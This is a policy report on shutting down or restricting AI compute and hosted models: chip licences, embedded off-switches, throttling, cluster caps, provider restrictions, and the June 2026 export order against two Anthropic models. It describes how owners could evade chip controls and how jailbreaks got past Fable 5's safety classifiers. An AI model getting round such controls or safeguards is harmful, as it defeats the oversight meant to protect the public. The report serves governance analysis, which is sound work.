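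Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Petrie would counter this by having the regulator supply more licences only after the chip gave signed evidence that it had used its old ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" meant to halt dangerous training runs worldwide, and hoarding would be a particular problem for this plan. If everyone held a month of licences, the pause would take up to a month to begin, and longer for anyone who had cheated.

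Existing chips may limit how short the regulator can make licences. The chip has to record each used licence in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence takes one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at 6.8 days per licence. Making them last five years would require licences of about 18 days, and a violator with four of those could run the chip for 73 days. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a random number at start-up and accept only a licence issued for that number. This needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the issuer every time the chip restarts.

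### What happens in a power cut?

In the 2024 design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off. An interruption at a random moment would waste half a licence on average, or 3.4 days. The chip keeps its unused licences, but each restart begins a new one. A hospital chip with four licences would therefore have none left after four power cuts, even if they all came on the same afternoon.

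A storm that cuts the power may well cut the network too, so the hospital could lose its unused allowance just when it could not get more. Backup power would prevent most of this. The rule does not affect a smuggler with a steady electricity supply. Petrie notes that saving the unused allowance safely would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot tamper with.

A later and more secure design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), is stricter about restarts. It builds thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and performs it only while it has an allowance. To get an allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner forwards it to the issuer, and the issuer returns a licence valid only for that number. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on,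 so a restarted chip needs a new licence before it can do any work.

The large number of blocks is meant to make tampering impractical. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat a firmware lock, which has relatively few places to attack. To unlock a chip with embedded blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat this on each chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, though Ansari thinks 40,000 may not be enough once each block has proper protection of its own.

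This design would put a heavy load on the issuer. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign files at that rate, but the service could never stop for long. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups for the network.

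### Reversible and permanent shutdown

An expired licence does not damage the chip, which resumes work when a new licence file arrives. A mistaken refusal is therefore fairly easy to put right.

Some designs add a permanent shutdown that responds to physical attacks on a chip. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. If sensors detected an attempt to break in, the system would erase the chip's secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to make the chip permanently unusable. Without its keys, the chip could no longer prove its identity, so it presumably couldn't renew its licence even if the fuses stayed intact.

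Destroying the chip is meant to stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers an enclosure that only reveals tampering sufficient where inspectors can visit and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. A government that has seized a data centre will not admit inspectors, and only a mechanism that acts on the spot can stop it from using the chips.

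Petrie and colleagues would keep the destruction mechanism separate from the processor that handles licences, so that no one could trigger it remotely. Without this separation, a hacker who broke into the licensing system could destroy hardware across the world. A faulty sensor or a technician's mistake could still set off the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives as a design goal but do not specify how rare they should be.

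Suppose one enclosure in 10,000 destroyed its contents by mistake each year. If a million chips each had their own enclosure, 100 would be lost annually, a loss the industry could easily absorb. Larger enclosures are quicker to design and deploy, but if each held a server with eight chips, a single mistake would destroy half of the hospital's 16 chips, and renewing the licence would not restore them.

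Even a reversible shutdown can become permanent. If every copy of the issuer's signing key were lost, nobody could produce new licences and all the chips would stop for good. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. The chip maker Nvidia cites this type of risk in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it states that its graphics processors do not and should not have kill switches. The company argues that kill switches would create single points of failure, and lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its chips.

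Nvidia's argument about single points of failure is strong. Its examples are weaker, because CNAS wants licensing mainly for specialised data-centre chips, not for every processor in a scanner. Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a licensing scheme could be public and its code open to inspection. The hospital would still depend on an outside licence issuer, even if it knew about the scheme.

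### Cutting power to a whole site

An authority can also stop chips by cutting power to the building that houses them. This works on any chip, including those made before licensing was considered. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat it as the reliable last resort for enforcing an international agreement on AI. In their system, all AI chips are kept in monitored facilities, to which inspectors at first have continuous access. If monitoring leaves any doubt, the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point.

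For a site-level shutdown, the authority has to know where the building is and be able to enforce its order there. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100-class chips, which draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. That finding rests on one public analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A site-level shutdown is therefore useful against large clusters where the authority can enforce its orders, while a chip-level shutdown could in principle reach a small group of smuggled chips whose location is unknown.

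*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends keeping chips in a few large data centres. Governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing over the network instead. This would make chips easier to find and switch off, but more of the computing used by hospitals, banks and utilities would be in the same buildings as the largest training runs. Cutting the power would then interrupt many more people who had broken no rule. If chips were easy to control individually, governments would have less reason to cut the power, which is partly why Koopmanschap and Barten want better methods of checking chips.

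A cloud provider can already act more precisely by suspending a single customer's account. This depends on the provider's cooperation, and the customer may be able to move to a provider in another country. But for a cluster rented from a company that obeys the regulator, suspension is the best form of shutdown available, because it is fast, easy to reverse and affects only the customer's own users.

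If chips had embedded security blocks, an authority able to cut a site's electricity for a minute could reset every allowance there to zero. The chips would then stay off until the issuer approved them again, so a refusal would take effect without the usual delay. An ordinary blackout would also shut down the chips in a compliant data centre until the issuer reapproved them.

### What could a regulator use in 2026?

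Very little of this exists at the chip level. The ratings below are from Ansari's April survey, alongside the available estimates of how long each method would take to build.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider suspends a customer | Deployable now | None |
| Digital licence built on chips' existing commercial security features | Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research | Three to six months for firmware, in Petrie's 2024 estimate |
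| Digital licence that hardware enforces against determined attackers | Needs research and development | 18 months to four years, then four years to spread |
| Embedded off-switches | Needs research and development | Years to design and make, and longer to replace older chips |

Ansari applies "needs research and development" to ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Forzani's thesis, which appeared a few days after the survey, goes a little further, since he built and verified a kill switch in chip-design code. But his circuit needs a signal to trigger it, so an owner could defeat it by blocking the signal, and nobody has put it into a commercial AI chip. Ma and Forzani still describe hardware enforcement as largely policy proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the methods for keeping monitored chips under control are "not yet finalized", and they give no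 development times.

Only the firmware version could arrive soon. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, though it was unclear whether it had enough spare memory. Petrie thought the work would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the licence would not need to distinguish between types of work.

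More than two years later, no AI chip needs a government's digital licence to run. The estimate may have been optimistic, but the larger obstacle is surely that only the chip maker can sign new firmware, and Nvidia, the leading chip maker, opposes the idea. It has moved towards notification instead. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company's tracking tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers roughly half a per cent.

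The hardened version is much further away. If chip makers began this month and the estimates above are right, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Some of the difficulty is physical, because a chip that gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat is hard to seal in a box. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its open questions how to combine tamper detection with the performance of high-end chips and how to include a self-destruct mechanism.

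CNAS proposes introducing the protections in stages, starting with firmware licences on chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and later chips would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections. This seems sensible, since even weak protection would stop a buyer without a laboratory. Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. A national government could probably break into individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical.

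None of these stages deals well with chips that unauthorised users already have. Petrie would require owners to install the new firmware as a condition of buying more chips or keeping their warranty, which might persuade a Malaysian cloud company. Someone running smuggled chips in Shenzhen has no warranty and would not install an update that could switch them off, so the chips already smuggled into China would keep working until they wore out or became obsolete. To halt a cluster this month, a regulator would have to go through the cloud provider or the building's operator, which would work only in a country where they would comply.

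## How can access be restricted by degrees?

A cloud provider that can suspend a customer can also take a milder step, such as halving the number of chips the customer may rent. Ansari lists limits on a customer's chips among the measures providers can use now. Graduated restriction suits a failed check that looks suspicious but would not justify a shutdown. Restricting chips that the licence holder owns is harder, because the limit has to work inside a machine the regulator does not control.

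Ideally, a restriction on chips would stop a 10,000-chip training cluster but leave a hospital's 16 chips useful. Researchers have proposed limiting a chip's speed, the number of chips that can work together, and the kinds of work an unlicensed chip can do.

### Slowing chips down

According to Ansari, the proposal to cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires comes from a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also accept a severe slowdown instead of a shutdown.

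At 1 per cent, the cluster would take about eight years to perform 10^25 operations instead of four weeks. But if the hospital's software normally reads a scan in ten seconds, it would need nearly 17 minutes. The cluster would still have as much computing power as 100 normal chips, six times what the hospital had before the cut. Applying the same percentage to users of such different sizes therefore works poorly. An allowance of 16 chips' worth of computing per owner would not affect the hospital and would cut the cluster by more than 99 per cent, but the issuer would need a reliable record of who owned which chips.

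A chip could also slow only some kinds of work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a throttle could restrict a single function, such as memory transfers.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once and then writes its answer piece by piece. When the researchers cut the chip's main cache (a store of fast memory) to an eighth of its size, reading slowed by 80 per cent and writing by only 3 per cent. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had the opposite effect: writing slowed by 80 per cent and reading by 3 per cent. The slowest of the settings they tested took full effect in about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently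 by mistake.)

They did not simulate training, but a smaller cache would probably slow it too, because training uses large matrix multiplications, as reading a prompt does. Software that analyses scans also processes a whole image at once, so a setting chosen to slow the cluster's training might slow the hospital's radiology just as much.

Another of their settings may be more useful where customers share hardware. It limits access to the small memory inside each processing core, and it can slow some cores while the rest run normally. A data centre could perhaps use it to slow a suspect customer without affecting a hospital using the same chip.

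Ma, Forzani and colleagues designed these controls mainly for an AI model that starts to misbehave, and they do not specify who or what would trigger the controls. A hostile owner could block an outside signal, so a licensed chip would have to slow down by default when its licence ran out.

Nvidia already restricts unlicensed use by degrees in its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one graphics processor. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that never obtained a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. One that had a licence but lost contact with the licence server gets seven days by default before its performance falls. Full speed returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid licence. Version 16 restricted unlicensed machines in two steps, slowing their computing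 work after 20 minutes and stopping it after 24 hours.

Regulators should copy the distinction between 20 minutes and seven days, giving the longer grace period to customers who have already held a licence, because they are more likely to have suffered a fault. But a week at full speed would take the 10,000-chip cluster well into a large training run, so the grace period should also depend on the number of chips. Nvidia's scheme is good evidence that slowing and restoring a chip's work is practical, though much weaker evidence that the method would withstand a determined attacker, because its purpose is to collect software fees.

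Intel On Demand, the other commercial precedent, has ended. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's code in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it.

### Limiting how many chips can work together

Training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips, whereas reading a scan takes only a few. Limiting connections is therefore a much better way than limiting speed to restrict the cluster without disrupting the hospital. With a cap of 16 connected chips, the hospital could carry on at full speed, but the cluster would split into 625 groups, each of which would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 operations by itself.

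O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", the supplier assembles chips into a pod with fast internal connections and slow external ones. Ansari mentions a proposal, from a BIS request for comments, to limit traffic leaving a pod to less than one gigabyte a second. In the "adjustable cap" design, each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with other chips whose identities it has verified, up to a permitted number. A regulator could lower the cap after a failed check and raise it later.

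The adjustable cap is more useful for enforcement because a pod's limits stay the same whatever its owner does. But the owner could block the message that lowers the cap, just as they could block a stop signal. Permission to run a large cluster would therefore have to expire unless the regulator renewed it. If permission expired, the chips would fall back to groups of 16 instead of stopping.

An owner might also get around either design. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between groups that are supposed to be separate. This would be much cheaper than breaking into every chip. Data could also travel through the server's ordinary processor, though more slowly.

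Better training methods may be a bigger problem. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to Ansari. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of such a model would leave a pod in 20 seconds at one gigabyte a second. A model a hundred times larger would take just over half an hour, which might be tolerable if the pods only had to exchange updates once or twice a day. A cap would make large training runs slower and more expensive, but it might not prevent them. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to affect digital licences less, so a regulator should also be able to withhold a licence.

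A cap also does little to prevent misuse of existing models. Each of the 625 groups could run its own copy of a trained model and use it for cyberattacks. A cap therefore suits a holder suspected of unlicensed training, but not one suspected of misusing a model.

For a service that depends on these chips, the main risk comes from maintenance. Chips fail regularly, and if a hospital replaced a broken one, the others might not connect to the replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem. Ansari puts limits built into chips in his lowest category, "speculative", but thinks data centres could fairly soon limit cluster size through their other equipment.

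### Work that a chip always permits

When the digital licence on a chip with a baseline ruleset expires, the chip reverts to a set of permitted uses that the issuer cannot take away. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights" for chip owners, because it limits the issuer's power.

They suggest two kinds of permitted use. One is any work on a cluster too small to do anything highly dangerous. The other is specific work that an authority has approved, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. Approval could let a hospital continue running trained models (inference) while training stopped.

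1. An authority tests the radiology model and its safeguards, then signs a digital fingerprint of both.
2. The hospital stores the signed approval on its server.
3. The hospital's licence expires, and its chips revert to the baseline ruleset.
4. Whenever someone starts a job, the processor that enforces the rules takes the job's fingerprint and looks for a matching approval.
5. The radiology model has one, so it runs at full speed. A training program has none, so the processor blocks it.

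Under the same rules, the 10,000-chip cluster could still read any number of scans, but it could not continue training its new model.

Petrie and colleagues note that if authorities approved most popular models, chips used for inference could routinely run without a licence. Only people who wanted to develop models or do other general computing would need to apply. This would suit essential services well, since their approved work would continue through a missed renewal or an outage at the licence issuer.

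The drawback, Petrie and colleagues warn, is that nobody could reliably fix a bug or loophole in a baseline ruleset later, because it would be difficult to force owners to install the new version. The usual way to make owners install an update is to restrict chips that lack it, but here that would only return the chip to the faulty baseline its owner wanted to exploit.

They give a similar warning about approved models, whose dangers may become clear only long after release. If an authority irrevocably approved a general chatbot and someone later found a way around its safeguards, every chip with the approval could keep running it. A model that only reads scans carries much less risk. Authorities should therefore approve narrow models readily but general ones rarely, if at all. The chatbot could run under an ordinary licence instead.

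Even with a narrow approval, a hospital whose licence had expired could be stuck with a faulty radiology model. The corrected version would have a different fingerprint and would need a new approval, so the hospital would have to wait for the authority to respond before using it.

Someone also has to decide who may sign approvals. Petrie and colleagues point out that a government able to approve its own work could undermine an international agreement. Like the other hardware in their design, the approval mechanism needs several years of development.

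### What a provider can restrict

Restricting access to a hosted model requires no new chips, because every request already passes through the provider's computers. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the measures a provider can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The provider can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, which capabilities they can access and what they use it for, and finally it can shut the model down. A provider can combine these measures, but none of them works on a model that people have already downloaded.

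The table below lists the main measures, with the likely consequences of each.

| Measure | Harm it reduces | What it leaves possible | What the provider needs beforehand | Effect on a dependent service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain users | Misuse by known offenders | Misuse through new accounts | Reliable identity checks | None, unless it shares the blocked account |
| Admit only listed users | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by listed users, or through their stolen accounts | A list of essential users | None if listed, total loss if not |
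| Limit the request rate | Harm that grows with volume | Harm that needs only a few answers | Figures for each customer's normal use | Delays, especially at busy times |
| Filter answers or remove features | Specific dangerous content or skills | Whatever the filter misses | Tested filters and removable features | Small, unless it needs the feature |
| Restrict uses or tools | Misuse for the banned purposes | Disguised use | Knowledge of what customers do | Severe if its own use is banned |
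| Withdraw the model | All misuse through the provider | Use of other models or leaked copies | A fallback for each essential user | It stops, or moves to its fallback |

Restrictions on use need particular care. O'Brien and colleagues include a ban on high-stakes applications, meaning those in which the model's failure or removal could do significant harm. If the model had become unreliable, the ban would be sensible because it would protect a hospital's patients, for example, from wrong answers. But if someone other than the hospital had broken a licence condition, the ban would punish the hospital only because its use of the model is high-stakes.

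A provider can also send a warning, which is milder than anything in the table. This takes almost no effort and will often be enough for a customer who has misunderstood the rules. A deliberate violator who receives a warning learns that the provider is watching and may hide the violations better, so warnings are most useful when the provider already suspects an honest mistake.

Another option is to route suspicious requests to a weaker model. This prevents harm that only the stronger model makes possible, and the customer still gets an answer. The provider must keep the weaker model running, and customers must test their software with it beforehand. Customers also need to know when the switch happens. In a hospital, for example, the weaker model may miss things that the stronger one would catch, and a radiologist who doesn't know about the switch will trust its results too much.

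Cloud companies already suspend accounts widely, according to Ansari. Suspension works less well for essential services because the account may belong to an intermediary. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are easier to identify than the people who use those customers' products. For example, a model provider may see only a software company's account, not the 40 hospitals the company serves.

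### What has to be ready beforehand

O'Brien and colleagues adapt their procedure from computer security incident response. The provider prepares, monitors the model's use, applies a restriction when necessary, and then fixes the problem and restores service. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise argues that restrictions need preset thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring.

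The provider must also decide which restrictions apply automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers when harm develops quickly or a company might be tempted to ignore its own rules, and human decisions when a case needs careful thought. Contracts should tell customers in advance that the provider may impose these limits.

Their two invented incidents show why a list of essential users helps and when it may fail. In one, a company raises its hourly request limit, and users start running agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some agents help to destabilise a small country's government, and others steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except the safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it has already listed. It contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss other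 systems they could use. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other safeguards, it lifts the limit.

In the other incident, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a company's filters. The company's own model starts giving out dangerous information, including a method for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to listed customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and moves safety-critical customers first to weaker systems or human operators.

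The decision seems right in both cases, but the incidents are fictional, and the real withdrawals that O'Brien and colleagues mention offer little guidance. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many services to depend on it.

### One failed check, from alarm to restoration

Suppose a provider's licence requires it to know who uses its most capable model. One customer, a software company, uses the model to summarise scan reports for 40 hospitals. Each hospital has its own access key, a code that its software sends with every request, and together the hospitals send 2,000 requests an hour. One evening, another 14,000 requests an hour begin to arrive through a key that belongs to no hospital.

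1. After 15 minutes, automatic monitoring shows that the account's traffic is eight times its normal level. This is weak evidence, since the company may have launched a new product. The provider limits the unknown key to 2,000 requests an hour and sends the company a warning. The hospitals' keys are exempt.
2. Two hours later, an analyst has read a sample of the requests and found that they ask for help with breaking into computer networks. The provider suspends the unknown key. It also notifies the authority, because it cannot show who the user was.
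3. The next morning, the company tells the provider that it did not create the key, so an intruder has probably stolen an administrator's password. Similar requests start to arrive through one hospital's key. The exemption is no longer safe, so the provider limits all 40 keys to summarising reports and turns off code writing and other tools. The hospitals still get their summaries.
4. On the third day, the company replaces every key and provides logs that show how the intruder got in. The provider confirms that the old keys no longer work. It restores the full model to two hospitals, then to the other 38 after two days without suspicious traffic.
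5. The provider sends the authority an account of the cause and the repairs. It keeps a more sensitive alarm on the account for a month.

The intruder sent 3,500 requests before the early limit took effect and 4,000 during the next two hours, for a total of 7,500. Without the limit, the total would have been 31,500. Suspending the key at the first alarm would have kept the total to 3,500, but it would have cut off an honest customer if the traffic had come from a new product.

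If the logs instead showed that the software company had been selling access to a banned user, the provider would have good grounds to close the account. It should still keep the summaries available long enough for the hospitals to move to a fallback, provided it can keep the banned user out in the meantime.

The provider could not have responded this way if all the hospitals had shared one key. It also had to know the account's normal traffic, have an analyst available in the evening, and be able to limit a key to one task. Restoring service in stages, as the government and Anthropic did with the model Mythos 5 in 2026, also requires a way to tell users apart.

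### Does a partial restriction leave too much danger?

Graduated restriction gives a violator more time than an immediate shutdown. This matters more when the harm grows with use, as it does in training. The 10,000-chip cluster can complete about 24 per cent of a 10^25-operation run in a week at full speed, but only 2.4 per cent at a tenth of that speed. A deep cut in speed on the first day is therefore much better than a shutdown that officials take a week to approve. A regulator is free to start with more than the mildest restriction, and should do so for a cluster of this size.

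Rate limits do not prevent harms that need only one answer. A limit of ten requests an hour would not stop somebody who could get a method for making a pathogen with a single request. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering out answers that contain dangerous biological or chemical designs, and using rate limits for harms such as mass-produced misinformation. If the filter fails and the provider cannot repair it quickly, as in their rabies example, the provider should withdraw the model.

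Even the permitted level of computing may be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues reply that people who want to do harm can almost always get a small amount of unrestricted computing, so controlling small-scale work achieves very little. This argument is convincing today, because anyone can buy a few chips and download a capable model. It would be less convincing if models that run on 16 chips became much more dangerous, and it does not cover someone who runs hundreds of small groups of chips at once.

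Ma, Forzani and colleagues argue that a throttled operator must either wait longer for answers of the same quality or switch to a weaker model, and that the delay allows time for an investigation. This is a good argument for throttling temporarily. But a dangerous model is still dangerous when it runs slowly, and a violator can wait for the results, so a restriction should come with a date by which somebody must decide whether to lift or tighten it.

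### Can an essential service run slowly?

A real-time system may fail when it slows down. Suppose the hospital receives ten scans an hour and its chips can read 12. At half speed they can read only six, so the queue grows by four every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 32 scans would be waiting, and a new scan would wait more than five hours. The slowest tolerable speed is the arrival rate divided by the normal capacity, which here is 10 ÷ 12, or 83 per cent. A hospital that received three scans an hour could cope with a quarter of normal speed, although each scan would take four times as long to read.

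Software may also stop working altogether. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says the limits on unlicensed virtual GPUs will prevent some applications from running correctly. A program that expects an answer within a few seconds may treat a late one as an error.

In some respects, a slowdown is worse than a shutdown. If the system stops, staff know to call a radiologist, but if it only slows down, they may keep waiting for a result that would arrive too late. The software should therefore display the expected delay and prompt staff to use their fallback once the delay exceeds a limit the hospital has set.

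It is better not to slow real-time services at all. A provider can remove functions that the hospital doesn't use, and a chip with a baseline ruleset could keep running the approved radiology model at full speed. Throttling suits training and other work that can wait. If a provider cannot separate the two kinds of work, it should ask customers how much delay they can tolerate and test their answers before it needs to throttle their access.

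## What happened when the US put a licence requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026?

A provider can restrict some users of a hosted model only if it can tell them apart from the rest. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

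The licence requirement was the first time anyone had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model, according to legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's posts and from government letters that reporters obtained.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
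| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives ask Commerce for its evidence and criteria |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models |
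| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards.

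The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Users can still sometimes get past a classifier with an unusually worded request, called a jailbreak. A jailbreak is narrow if it unlocks one kind of behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

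### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required an individually validated licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic's own foreign employees were included. The requirement took effect immediately and would last "until further notice".

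Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The procedure is fast because it avoids public consultation. In this case it also avoided review by other departments, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July, according to S&P Global (2026).

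Anthropic had not needed a licence until the letter arrived, so it had not broken any licence conditions and had not seen any that it could have prepared to meet.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, similarly said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model and that it had refused, according to Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter gave no details of the concern.

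These accounts could all be true if officials asked for a withdrawal by phone and Anthropic wanted to see proof first. Without a dated record of the conversations, outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic had days or only hours to fix the problem. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The same person described daily meetings since the administration contacted Anthropic on the day of the letter. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members, from both parties, asked Commerce when it had first raised its concern and whether Anthropic had been able to respond.

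Customers had no warning. The letter arrived at 11.21 pm Paris time, so a user there could have lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

### How dangerous was the safeguard bypass?

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable.

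Anthropic responded by trying the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If that is right, an attacker could have got everything in the report from another model on the evening of the shutdown. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon had the original report and the government had reviewed the evidence, so either could have exposed a false claim.

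The government's case goes beyond what Amazon found. The classifiers were the main barrier between the public and a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and three days after the release, nobody could rule out that a small hole in them was the first sign of a larger one. According to the letter, officials saw a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Waiting is also especially risky in cybersecurity, because an attacker who has found a vulnerability can still use it after losing access to the model.

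This seems enough to justify a brief suspension of Fable 5 while experts examined the report. A suspension of nearly three weeks is harder to justify, unless the government had evidence it has not made public. Kessler told Congress the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but Commerce did not publish that evaluation.

The public accounts conflict even about which model had the problem. Anthropic described a way around Fable's safeguards, which partners using Mythos 5 had no need to bypass because they already had the less restricted version. The official who spoke to Axios described a jailbreak of Mythos.

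### Why a ban on foreigners also shut out Americans

Anthropic could presumably have blocked connections from abroad that evening, but this would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreign persons inside the US, such as an Indian engineer working in Chicago. The company wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so the only way to comply immediately was to disable the models for everyone.

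This is harder when the customer is a business. In the earlier example of a software company serving 40 hospitals, each hospital had its own access key, which was enough to isolate an intruder. But a key identifies only the hospital, not the nationality of the radiologist using it. To obey an order like this one, the provider would have had to get every hospital to check its staff's nationality and then rely on the answers.

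Lutnick's letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A provider would risk prosecution if it let a few foreigners through, but could shut out millions of Americans without breaking any export rule. Given that and the lack of a grace period, most companies would probably have done what Anthropic did.

The order was written as a graduated restriction but had the effect of a hard shutdown. It is unclear whether more notice would have prevented this, because the government lifted the order before Anthropic had to show how long it would take to build a reliable nationality check. A week's notice might have been enough to set up checks for business customers that already had records of their employees' immigration status, but probably not for the general public.

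Commerce used a simpler solution for Mythos 5 when it relaxed the order on 26 June. It exempted named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check an individual's nationality. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had chosen its Mythos partners itself, so it already knew who they were. If Lutnick had written the exemption into his first letter, trusted American defenders could have kept the model throughout, and the government could still have cut off everyone else.

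### What customers lost and what they used instead

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the strongest one left. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) appears to be the only study that measured how the shutdown affected work. Hua tracked the public GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable.

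Developers in the first group switched models almost immediately. While Fable 5 was available, 82 per cent of their pull requests listed it as the model used. During the suspension less than 1 per cent did, and 75 per cent listed Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was a noticeably weaker model, having scored 69 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against Fable's 80 per cent.

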